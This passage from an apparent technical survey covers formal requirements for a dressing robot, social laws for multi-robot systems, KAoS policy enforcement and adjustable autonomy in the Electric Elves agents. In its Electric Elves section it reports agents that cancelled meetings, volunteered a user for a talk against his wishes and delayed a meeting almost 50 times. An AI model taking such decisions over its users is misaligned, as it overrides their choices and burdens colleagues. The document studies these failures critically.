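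Taylor and colleagues had already sorted the English requirements by the aspect of teamwork each one concerns, and Chakraborty and colleagues kept that classification. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) developed the categories in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, using 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and aviation standards. When they tried the categories on another 448 requirements, they could place 412.

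| Category | What it covers | English requirements | Distinct FRETISH requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Data about the state of the robot, the person and the task | 11 | 9 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and with whose permission | 10 | 10 |
| Communication and decision support | Alerts, advice and explanations that influence a choice | 42 | 35 |
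| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and recovering from failures | 48 | 42 |
| Team performance monitoring | How well the people and robots are working | 1 | 1 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What the robot must be able to do, and the human's power to override it | 34 | 20 |
| Total | | 146 | 117 |

All 146 requirements came from a hazard analysis, but only a third are in the safety category. Almost as many are about communication, because a user who misunderstands the robot may move at the wrong moment.

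Merging requirements can also discard information. One English requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when she spoke. Both became one FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to stop the audio once it detects speech. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this sentence no longer covers the duty to listen. A robot with a broken microphone would satisfy the sentence because it would never detect speech.

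### Whether any robot could meet all the requirements

Requirements that are reasonable individually may be impossible to satisfy together. A set of requirements is *realizable* if some system could satisfy all of them, whatever its environment does. The analysis starts by separating inputs, which the environment controls, from outputs, which the system controls (Katis, 2022, *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*). The person being dressed is part of the environment, so the robot must be able to meet its requirements however she behaves, unless the engineers write down assumptions about her.

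Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realizability check on each category separately. FRET divides each category into groups of connected requirements and passes them to another program, Kind 2. In the safety category, Kind 2 crashed on one group, ran out of time on two, and found four that no system could satisfy from the first time point. The capabilities category had several timeouts and three errors of the same kind, and similar errors appeared in the control and communication categories. The check found no problems in information sharing or in performance monitoring, which has only one requirement.

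The researchers attribute the errors at the first time point to missing assumptions about how a session begins. The requirement about completing the dressing task can lead to such an error because it fails at once if *complete* is true at the start. If the engineers classify *complete* as an input, the check will include sessions that begin with the task already complete, where no robot could comply. The engineers would have to add the assumption that no session begins this way.

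The check also found a conflict in the communication category. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Another made the robot use more than one channel, such as speech and a touchscreen, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. If a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot can't meet both requirements, because it would have to confirm immediately and also use several channels first. A third requirement, about loud background noise, conflicted with the first in the same way.

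Chakraborty and colleagues proposed rewriting the first requirement so that the robot must use several channels before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but did not report the result. The revision removes this contradiction, but it also removes the duty to confirm. "Before" only puts events in order, so a robot that never confirms anything satisfies the new version. Another requirement would have to impose the duty.

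The check's favorable results are less reassuring because it ignores probabilities and ran on only one category of requirements at a time. It could not have found a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement. Such conflicts are plausible, since a single hazard about unclear commands had produced requirements in three categories.

### Where judgment enters

FRETISH cannot express "timely," so the dressing expert chose numbers based on experience with laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement, where a tick is one step of the model, and 30 seconds in others. The requirement for timely corrective action now includes the term F[0,30] *corrected*, which means that the correction must happen within the next 30 seconds. A monitor can check this deadline, but a robot could leave a user's arm twisted in a sleeve for 29 seconds and still meet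 it.

The expert discussions took about ten hours over ten weeks, or roughly four minutes per requirement. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues spent about 30 hours with an aerospace company checking whether 21 requirements for an aircraft's sensors matched their intended meaning, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement. The comparison is rough because the dressing expert also reviewed requirements outside those ten hours. Still, a second expert might well have chosen different limits, and the study did not test this.

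The requirement to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became a detection probability of at least 0.9. That is a low standard for a robot in contact with a frail person. If a dressing session involves ten potential collisions and the robot detects each one independently with probability 0.9, it has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one. The aircraft requirements require a probability above 0.99 of detecting a runway obstruction in one case and above 0.9999 in others.

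The formula itself has a more technical problem. FRET translated the collision requirement as

P≥1[G(*potential* → P≥0.9[*detected*])]

The operator P≥0.9[…] means that the statement in brackets has a probability of at least 0.9, given the current state. But *detected* describes the current state, in which the robot either has or has not detected the collision, so the probability is always 1 or 0, and replacing 0.9 with 0.5 would change nothing. The formula therefore requires the robot to detect every potential collision, which is much stricter than the expert intended. Mavridou and colleagues had noticed this effect when they added probabilities to FRETISH, and they placed the probability field before the timing field partly to avoid it. The problem returns with "immediately" because the brackets then contain nothing about the future. With "at the next timepoint", the inner term would be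 P≥0.9[X *detected*], and changing 0.9 would change the requirement.

Dressing experts could easily miss such an error, because the FRETISH sentence reads as they would expect. Language models may speed up the writing of formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements and had them explain each formula in plain language for non-experts. Even if a model drafts the formula, someone still has to decide how long a person can safely wait.

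The conditions in a formula also depend on sensors and on the physical situation. If the tracking software mistakes a coat stand for the user, *lost* stays false and the robot may keep moving. Even *stopped* is not always a safe state. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues point out that standards often recommend emergency stops to prevent collisions, but that a robot may hurt someone if it stops while dressing them or helping them keep their balance.

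### Hazards missing from the list

Formalization starts from the list of hazards, so it can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had a second researcher check their analysis for weaknesses. The analysis had left out accidents in which the robot injures a pet or a relative who comes within reach. It could also miss problems with the timing of joint actions, and harm that builds up over months, such as a user becoming dependent because the robot helps too often. They suggested adding the guide word "periodically" so that analysts would consider repetition, and involving healthcare experts who would recognize the effects.

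Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, involved such people before the hazard analysis began. Their prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. Radiographers, radiologists and roboticists helped map the procedure, and representatives of a spinal injuries charity described the difficulties patients face. The team then applied SHARD and STPA, as in the dressing study, but listed the radiographer's errors separately from the patient's. For example, a radiographer may approve a movement without reviewing its safety margins, and a patient may be unable to communicate that she is in pain.

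Many of the hazards Stefanakos and colleagues found came from premature actions and misread signals while every component worked properly. MammoBot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command in less than a second, but a fast response is dangerous if the patient isn't ready. Under the revised requirement, the robot carries out a command only after it has finished starting up and the patient is ready and in a valid posture. The one-second limit applies only from then on. Another requirement adds a waiting period after any change of posture. These changes make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment. The researchers left the requirements in English, however, so they could not run a realizability check to find out whether the additions conflict.

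Both studies rely on experts to imagine what could go wrong. *MOMUx*, by Olesk, Russell Bernal and Cleland-Huang, instead observed 12 teams supervising swarms of drones in a simulator. It identified 35 events in which people lost track of the situation or failed to coordinate, and used them to derive 24 requirements that were new or clarified existing ones. This approach can uncover hazards that nobody had thought of, but it needs a realistic simulator and will usually miss rare events. A breakdown that occurs in one session out of a thousand has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 12 sessions.

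## Rules shared by a whole team

The dressing robot's requirements apply to a single machine, and one group of engineers can review all of them. But a warehouse or hospital may use robots from several manufacturers, and the engineers who program one robot usually can't change the software in the others. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a planned Stanford building for about 100 mobile robots, which different members of a department would program individually. No single programmer could reasonably anticipate every interaction, and all the robots would need reprogramming whenever one joined or left. With so many robots, negotiating whenever paths crossed might mean negotiating at every step, and referring these conflicts to a central controller might overload it with requests.

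Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed settling most of these conflicts in advance with a *social law*, a set of restrictions on what every agent may do. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they never collide head-on, even without exchanging messages. Each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and in return can rely on how the other robots will behave.

### Useful social laws

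In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*) that forbids action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* is true. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. A legal plan assigns every state an action that the law allows there. The designers select *focal states*, the states that agents may need to start from or reach, such as being at a particular loading dock. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent in *s*₁ has a legal plan that is certain to take it to *s*₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. A ban on all movement would not be useful, because no robot could get from one dock to another.

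Their traffic example shows how much the choice of law matters. Robots move one step at a time between the points of an *n* × *n* grid, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. If the robots have no sensors, a law can require all of them to keep moving along one winding loop that passes through every point. They never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot that needs to reach the point directly behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

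A second law works only if robots can sense others one point away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original, with neighboring lanes running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and in a tie the robot traveling along a column has priority. Further rules give each robot a fixed route, with a compulsory wait, through the square that contains its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that robots never collide under this law. If the grid is large compared with the number of robots, a trip takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. Most of the delay comes from the wait, when a robot can switch off its engine, so the delay uses almost no extra energy.

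Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand and proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof uses the standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". They constructed an agent that can get past each condition only by taking an action that stands for one of its terms, and that action works only if the law forbids the action for the opposite term. Any useful law for this agent therefore solves the logic problem. This difficulty matters less because designers need to find a law only once, before the robots start work. The search also becomes much easier if an agent's state divides into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a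 few laws affect each one.

The definition of a useful law requires a plan that always succeeds, which is too strict when actions sometimes fail. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much reward each agent can lose because of the others. Each agent plans with a Markov decision process as if the others were following some default behavior, such as standing still. *E* is the total reward it expects from its best plan, and *F* is the reward it can expect in the worst case when all the agents carry out their best plans together. A system is *α*-robust if *F*/*E* is at least *α* for every agent. If a robot expects a reward of 10 from its best plan and 8 in the worst case, its *F*/*E* is 0.8.

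A stricter law can raise *α* and still leave the robots worse off. In simulations where fast moves sometimes sent a robot to the wrong square, Fernandez and colleagues tested a law that required every robot to move slowly. The law helped two robots that passed each other in adjacent lanes. When two robots swapped opposite corners and could move only clockwise, it helped them on small grids but left them worse off on larger ones.

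These results all assume that every agent obeys the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked in 1995 how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents, and Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to obey. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still calls relaxing this assumption an urgent problem. Fernandez and colleagues also make it, though they cite earlier work on *k*-robustness, which measures whether a system of rules still works when some agents ignore it. In a human-agent team, a well-meaning person who is distracted or in a hurry may also break a rule.

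### Norms and policy rules

In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003) distinguish norms, which give agents reasons to comply, from policy rules, which take the choice away from them. Designers may write norms in advance, or agents may learn and adopt them through their own reasoning. Incentives and sanctions support these norms. For example, a calendar assistant that keeps moving other people's meetings might lose access to their calendars.

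A policy rule is an explicit permission, prohibition or obligation that an authority imposes from outside. Administrators can introduce or withdraw it while the agents are running. An agent doesn't have to consent to the rule or have any information about it, so the rule can govern very simple, faulty or malicious agents. Wherever possible, separate software blocks a violation before it happens. Prevention matters most for physical harm, because a sanction against a robot can't undo an injury. By this classification, Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints are closer to norms than to policy rules, because the agent's own planner applies them.

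In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues compare policy rules to stop signs and speed limits, which coordinate traffic but don't plan anyone's route. One example is a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts inside spacecraft. A policy rule would let the robot choose its own path but require it to signal for some seconds before moving far, so that it doesn't hit someone in the head without warning.

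### How KAoS applies rules

Bradshaw and colleagues built KAoS, a set of services that manages policy rules for software agents and robots. It has four types of rule:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | Maintenance robots may enter the press bay |
| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | No robot may enter the press bay |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | A robot must acknowledge requests |
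| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | A robot need not acknowledge direct steering commands |

A rule can apply to one agent, to a class such as maintenance robots, to a group such as a rescue team, or to all agents in a particular place. Administrators can list a group's members or define the group by a shared property. For instance, a rule covering every robot in a room applies to a robot only while it is there. Later versions also attached rules to roles, so a robot that becomes team leader takes on the leader's duties without being reprogrammed.

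An administrator writes a rule by choosing terms from menus. A central directory checks the rule against existing ones and sends it to guards, which are programs on the machines where the agents run. The guards activate enforcers, which intercept actions and block any that a rule forbids. The strongest enforcers are part of the operating system or the virtual machine that runs the agents, because they work no matter how an agent was written. Others require the agent's developer to make a small change to its code, and agents without the change usually receive very limited permissions.

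Obligations are harder to enforce, because blocking actions can't make an agent do something. If an agent must report to its supervisor every five minutes, an enforcer can usually only detect a missed report and respond, for example by reducing the agent's permissions. KAoS can also use an *enabler*, which requests the agent's status and sends the report on its behalf. An obligation is easier to enforce when it must be met before another action. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that robots must beep before they move. The enforcer intercepts each movement command, so it can enforce the beep before the robot moves.

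### Resolving conflicts between rules

When different people write rules for the same agents, some of the rules will conflict. KAoS detects three kinds of conflict: one rule permits an action that another forbids, one requires an action that another waives, or one requires an action that another forbids. It finds these conflicts even when one rule uses a broader term than the other. For example, it can detect a conflict between a rule about "robots" and one about "maintenance robots" because its vocabulary defines maintenance robots as a kind of robot.

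KAoS sorts the rules by priority and compares each rule with those below it. If two conflict, it leaves the higher-priority rule unchanged and narrows the lower one just enough to remove the overlap. Bradshaw and colleagues call this *harmonization*.

Suppose a factory has four delivery robots, two maintenance robots, and a restricted zone with separate bays for a press, an oven and a store. The safety manager forbids all robots from entering the zone. The press then breaks down, and an engineer instructs the maintenance robots to enter the press bay, giving this instruction a higher priority than the ban. The maintenance robots are now required to enter a bay that the ban forbids them from entering.

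Each rule covers a set of robot–bay pairs. The ban covers *A* × *B*, where *A* is the set of six robots and *B* the set of three bays, for a total of 18 pairs. The instruction covers *C* × *D*, where *C* contains the two maintenance robots and *D* only the press bay, so it covers 2 pairs. KAoS subtracts the second set from the first:

(*A* × *B*) \ (*C* × *D*) = ((*A* \ *C*) × *B*) ∪ ((*A* ∩ *C*) × (*B* \ *D*))

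Here \ means "without," ∩ means "the members common to both," and ∪ combines two sets. The first part covers the four delivery robots and all three bays, or 12 pairs. The second covers the two maintenance robots and the other two bays, or 4 pairs. KAoS therefore replaces the original ban with one rule that forbids the delivery robots to enter any bay and another that forbids the maintenance robots to enter the oven or the store. If the rules also specified a time of day, the formula would have a third part. KAoS shows the user the result for approval and keeps a link to the original ban so it can be recovered later.

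Narrowing the ban may not be enough to let the maintenance robots in. KAoS administrators choose a default for each group of agents, either permitting everything that no rule forbids ("democracy") or forbidding everything that no rule permits ("tyranny"). Under "tyranny", the engineer would also have to write a positive authorization for the robots.

If the ban had the higher priority, KAoS would cut back the instruction instead. Both of the instruction's pairs lie inside the ban, so nothing would remain of the instruction and the press would stay broken. The outcome depends on numbers that users assign by hand, which don't reflect the rules' purposes. If the ban protects a technician working beside the press, it should prevail, but if it protects a freshly painted floor, the repair is probably more important. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to let users base priority on other criteria, such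 as the author's authority, the age of the rule, or a general preference for prohibitions. These criteria would make the choice more consistent, but none depends on whether anyone is in the bay.

The three kinds of conflict also involve only one action at a time. If one rule requires a robot to hold a part steady at the workbench and another requires it to go to the press bay, the robot can't do both, even though neither rule forbids what the other requires. The realizability check on the dressing requirements tested for impossible combinations of this kind. Bradshaw and colleagues left a related problem, competition for limited resources, to future work.

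### Obligations that bind the whole team

Some duties can't sensibly be assigned to one agent in advance. An obligation to keep the crew safe may require a vehicle, a surgeon or both, depending on what goes wrong and who is nearby. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore added *collective obligations* to KAoS. These make the whole team responsible without specifying who must act.

Other rules turn the collective obligation into individual tasks. If the team has a leader, members must tell the leader about any event that triggers the obligation. The leader must then take on the obligation personally, and may make a plan and ask members to carry out parts of it. If there is no leader, a member who learns of the event and can fulfill the obligation must take it on, and the directory accepts only the first member to register. A member who notices the event but can't fulfill the obligation must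 alert the whole team.

Designers can appoint a leader in advance or let one volunteer. Requests can go to individuals or to the whole team. The leader can coordinate every step, or members can notify each other when it is their turn. Together, these choices allow eight kinds of team. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrated the two extremes in a simulated Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers. One astronaut, Benny, is at risk of hypothermia because his spacesuit has failed. In the most centralized team, his colleague Brenda alerts the leader, Herman, who asks a rover to bring Benny to the habitat. Once Benny is there, Herman asks Albert to operate on him and finally asks Anne to nurse him. In the least centralized team, Brenda alerts all six others and Anne takes the lead. She sends the team all three tasks at once, along with the order to do them in, and a rover, Albert and Herman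 each take one.

The centralized version used seven messages. The leaderless version used eleven, five of them addressed to the whole team, but it didn't depend on Herman being available. The prototype showed that the same general rules can produce both patterns with very little teamwork code in the agents. The researchers didn't measure speed or success, so it did not show which kind of team would save Benny sooner. They also left the handling of failed plans to future work. In the centralized version, if Albert never finishes the operation, Herman keeps waiting and never asks for nursing. If nobody in a leaderless team can fulfill the obligation, everyone may receive the alert and no one will act.

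A 2008 demonstration tested KAoS on physical robots. Two people and five robots searched a cluttered pier for an intruder. The commander, who couldn't see the pier directly, formed two teams by voice, one with a robot leading another robot and one with a human lieutenant leading two robots. During the mission, the commander also added an obligation by voice, requiring the team leaders to report when their teams had sealed off both ends of the pier. After a robot found the intruder, the lieutenant tried to use the fifth robot, which belonged to neither team. KAoS blocked his order because robots could accept orders only from their own chain of command. He asked the commander, who assigned the robot to his team. This immediately put the robot under his authority, and the capture succeeded.

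The demonstration showed that people can reorganize a mixed team and change its rules during a task. It had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the rules improved the search. Blocking the lieutenant's order forced him to get permission while the intruder was still free. If the commander had been out of contact, a rule meant to prevent confusion might have let the intruder escape.

### Missing rules and human teammates

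KAoS can resolve conflicts only between rules that someone has written, and its default applies in situations that nobody anticipated. The "democracy" default allows a harmful action that no one thought to forbid, while the "tyranny" default may block a rescue that no one thought to permit. Feltovich and colleagues acknowledge that they had made limited progress in adapting rules to different contexts, and had done even less work on how to revise rules that repeatedly lead to bad results.

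Rules can also assign duties to people, but KAoS can't make people perform them. The Mars simulation avoided this problem because its astronauts were programs that looked up and carried out their obligations. A real surgeon may be asleep or may disagree with the plan. On the pier, KAoS could block the lieutenant's order because a robot had to accept it, but it couldn't have stopped him from running after the intruder himself. If a factory rule requires a technician to stay behind a line, the software can only detect that she has crossed it. Designers therefore need a second rule for the machines, such as one that makes them slow down or stop while she is across it.

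### Shared rules on current platforms

Recent platforms still keep rules outside the agents but rely less on hand-set priorities. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announces a service from Amazon's cloud division that lets security and operations teams set rules for software agents without changing the agents' code. A gateway checks each request before an agent can use a tool, much as a KAoS enforcer does. According to AWS, the service denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides every permission. This removes the need to rank rules, but an urgent exception can't override a ban, so somebody has to rewrite the ban itself.

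AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documentation describes rules that permit or forbid actions, but none that directly require them. A rule can still forbid a money transfer until someone has approved it, so a duty to seek approval can be written as a condition on the transfer.

The German automotive industry association VDA publishes a standard set of messages that lets one control system direct mobile robots from different manufacturers. VDA (2026) announced in April that version 3.0 was the first to take account of robots that navigate freely. The specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), lets the control system divide a site into zones with different rules. Like KAoS, it applies rules by place, but a fixed table determines what happens where zones overlap. A "blocked" zone overrides every other type, and the lowest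 of several speed limits applies. One-way and two-way zones must not overlap, because the specification doesn't define what a robot should do there.

In the factory example, an engineer could not override a blocked zone by giving the repair a higher priority. The operator would instead make the press bay a "release" zone, which a robot may enter only with permission from the control system, and grant permission only to the maintenance robots. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must stay out. Permission can expire or be withdrawn, but the control system must assume that a robot still has permission until the robot confirms the withdrawal. Otherwise, if a wireless message got lost, a second robot might enter while the first is still inside.

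VDA states that the specification is not a safety standard. It covers only communication between the control system and the robots, so a technician who walks into a release zone does not request permission, and the control system may have no information that she is there.

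## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

A robot that waits for permission to enter a zone can't hit anyone inside it, but its delivery is late. Asking a person also interrupts them, others may have to wait for the answer, and the answer may never come. Researchers on mixed initiative therefore began to treat asking as an action that the agent weighs against acting alone or doing nothing.

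### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out such a comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people make appointments from their email. Whenever a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help.

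Only two differences between these utilities affect the decision. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when she wants help, and let *L* be the loss from acting when she doesn't. Acting has the higher expected utility if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

For example, if opening the calendar has a benefit of 0.6 and a loss of 0.3, the program should open it once *p* exceeds one third. Sending an unwanted invitation to a client might have a loss of 0.9, which raises the threshold to 0.6 if the benefit stays the same.

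LookOut acted when it was confident, asked the user when it was less confident, and otherwise did nothing. If the user ignored the question, LookOut waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This worked because nobody else depended on the user's answer. When several people are waiting to find out whether a meeting will start, they all lose time if the user doesn't answer.

### The Electric Elves

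The Electric Elves were software agents that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute in 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could postpone a meeting, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a talk. It tracked the user's location with sensors such as a GPS device. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, the project was originally about coordination among software agents. The question of how much each agent should decide for itself came up unexpectedly, along with problems of privacy and social norms.

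*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version of Friday that learned from examples. Friday recorded a dozen facts about each situation, then asked its user what she would do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From her answers it learned two decision trees (branching series of tests), one to choose an action and one to choose who should decide. When the second tree gave a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her reply, while her colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The researchers then made Friday act alone if she did not reply within five minutes.

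This version failed badly once the group used it around the clock. Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Two of these mistakes came partly from drawing too broad a rule from a few examples, and much more training data might have prevented them. The time limit was a design flaw because it returned control to the agent after five minutes, no matter how serious a wrong guess would be. The agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times applied its rule correctly, but it didn't consider the nuisance to everyone else or plan ahead. One longer delay would have disrupted the group less.

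### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*. Each strategy is a planned sequence of steps that either give the decision to someone or change the team's arrangements to gain time. For example, *H*(5)*A* means the human has five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. *HDA* adds a coordination change, *D*, such as postponing the meeting. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

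Comparing strategies requires four quantities. The values in the last column are an illustration, not data from the project.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | How good a person's or agent's decision is likely to be | 10 for the person, 4 for the agent |
| Response probability | How likely a reply is to arrive by a given time | Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so the average wait is five minutes |
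| Wait cost | Harm to the team from having no decision after *t* minutes | *t*²/10 |
| Coordination change | The price of gaining time, and how much it relieves the pressure | None at first |

If the agent acts at once, the result is worth 4. Waiting indefinitely always gets it the better decision, but the delay reduces the value of the result. With replies at this rate, the average of *t*² is 2/0.2² = 50, so the average loss from waiting is 5 and the result is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

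The agent can do better by asking and later taking control back. Suppose *T* minutes have passed without a reply. Over the next short interval, the chance of a reply grows at 0.2 per minute, and a reply is worth 10 − 4 = 6 more than the agent's own decision. Waiting therefore gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 per minute. Meanwhile the wait cost rises at *T*/5 per minute, the derivative of *T*²/10. The agent should wait as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

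*T*/5 = 1.2, so *T* = 6

The chance of no reply within six minutes is *e*^(−1.2), or about 30 percent. The average decision is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and waiting subtracts about 1.7 on average, which leaves about 6.5. Under a rule against acting alone, the agent would have to wait indefinitely, and the result would be worth 5, about 1.5 less.

How much value such a rule loses depends heavily on how bad the agent's own decision might be. If the agent might cancel a meeting with the director, its decision could be worth −20 instead of 4. The same calculation then gives a limit of 30 minutes, by which time the person has almost certainly replied, so the rule against acting alone loses almost no value. A fixed limit of five minutes would yield about −2.4, far worse than waiting. The Electric Elves ran into roughly this problem.

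Slow replies have the opposite effect. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at her workstation and an hour for one with a handheld computer. If replies take an hour on average, waiting indefinitely in the illustration is worth −710, and the agent should act almost immediately.

Postponing the meeting can be better than either choice. Suppose the agent postpones after six minutes of silence. This carries a penalty of 1, but it resets the penalty for waiting to its starting level and gives the person six more minutes to reply. The option to postpone raises the expected value from about 6.5 to about 7. Scerri and colleagues found that postponement helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because extra time makes little difference if the person answers quickly or never answers.

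They also proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. For example, if the harm from waiting rises at a constant rate and a reply is always equally likely in the next minute, the comparison between waiting and acting never changes, so an agent that was right to ask has no reason to take control back. In simulations with randomly generated groups of decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 percent of cases.

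### Choosing a strategy during the day

The Electric Elves chose their strategies with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For each meeting, the states recorded facts such as the time, the user's location, and whether she had replied. An algorithm then computed a decision policy, which gave the best action for each of 2,800 states. The policy let Friday change its strategy when the user left her office, where she usually answered faster. The model also gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty, so no agent could repeat the series of almost 50 delays.

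Scerri and colleagues used approximate figures for a small meeting to calculate the value of each option when the user was in her office. They got 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for waiting indefinitely. When she was away from the department, the value of waiting indefinitely fell to about −60 million. That number is so large because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so it is good evidence only that waiting forever is a poor choice.

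In experiments that varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked its user most often at intermediate values. When the penalty was low, a wrong guess did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was high, Friday also decided alone because it couldn't risk a slow reply, even though its judgment was poor. An agent that maximizes expected value can therefore take a decision away from a person just when a mistake would matter most to her.

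### Constraints set by users

Some users wanted to guarantee that certain decisions would come to them. They also knew things about their own habits that the designers didn't, but few people can express such knowledge as rewards and transition probabilities. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users add four kinds of constraint through a simple form:

| Constraint | What the decision policy must ensure |
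|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever entering the state is 0 |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever entering the state and taking the action there is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching the state and taking the action there is 1 |

Several users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid every action except "ask" when she was in her office at the time of a meeting, because she knew that she would always answer. If she is right, such a rule loses very little in the illustration above, where waiting indefinitely is worth 9.8 out of 10 with an average reply time of one minute.

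Forbidding a state also forbids any action that might lead to it. For example, if noon is a forbidden meeting time, the agent may not take any action that could move the meeting to noon. If the constraints rule out every action in some earlier state, that state becomes forbidden too, and so does any action that might lead to it.

This causes little trouble in an office, where a meeting moves to noon only if someone moves it, but it would severely limit a robot arm at a workbench. Suppose a technician forbids any state in which a part falls on her hands, and the arm has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping a part whenever it holds one above them. The constraint then forbids holding a part there. If every way out of that position also carries some risk, the constraint forbids lifting the part across the bench, and perhaps picking it up at all.

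To apply the constraints, the algorithm computes for each state whether the agent risks breaking a prohibition, which requirements it is certain to meet, and its expected reward. It compares actions in that order, so prohibitions have the same strict priority as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints. This order can't always rank two actions, because each may guarantee a requirement that the other doesn't.

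Avoiding forbidden states is a safety property in Lamport's sense, and reaching required states is a liveness property. If an agent could keep asking a user who might or might not answer each time, she would eventually answer with probability 1. But no fixed number of attempts guarantees an answer, so the algorithm counts the requirement as unmet. An agent that can't satisfy all the constraints can detect this in advance and tell the user.

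Scerri and colleagues proved that the resulting decision policy never breaks a prohibition when the constraints make that possible. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover events that the model wrongly gives a probability of 0. Together, the ten constraints that users had written also eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 percent.

Pynadath and Tambe had presented the four kinds of constraint in 2001 as a response to the "call to arms" in the title of Weld and Etzioni's paper. Weld and Etzioni had asked how to define harm, how to avoid it without excessive computation, how to resolve conflicts between harm and the agent's goals, and when to stop a person from harming herself. Pynadath and Tambe's approach also leaves the definition of harm to users, but it works when actions have uncertain effects. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the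 number of constraints, and the strict priority resolves conflicts. The last question remains largely open, because the agents' model treated any answer from the user as correct.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, or cancelled for reasons such as travel. The agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own, and people made the rest. The agents also picked the winner in five of the seven auctions to choose a speaker for the group's research meeting.

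Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four serious mistakes after the MDP replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Group members also sent very few emails to announce delays. Real people used the system for several months, but they included its designers, and the researchers didn't run the old and new versions side by side. They also acknowledged that user feedback was too subjective to show whether the agents made the best available choices.

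People adapted to the agents as well. Some users arrived a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't count them as late and postpone the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. The model included no penalty for either, so the system could perform well by its own measure while imposing on the people it served.

### Delegation in chains of agents

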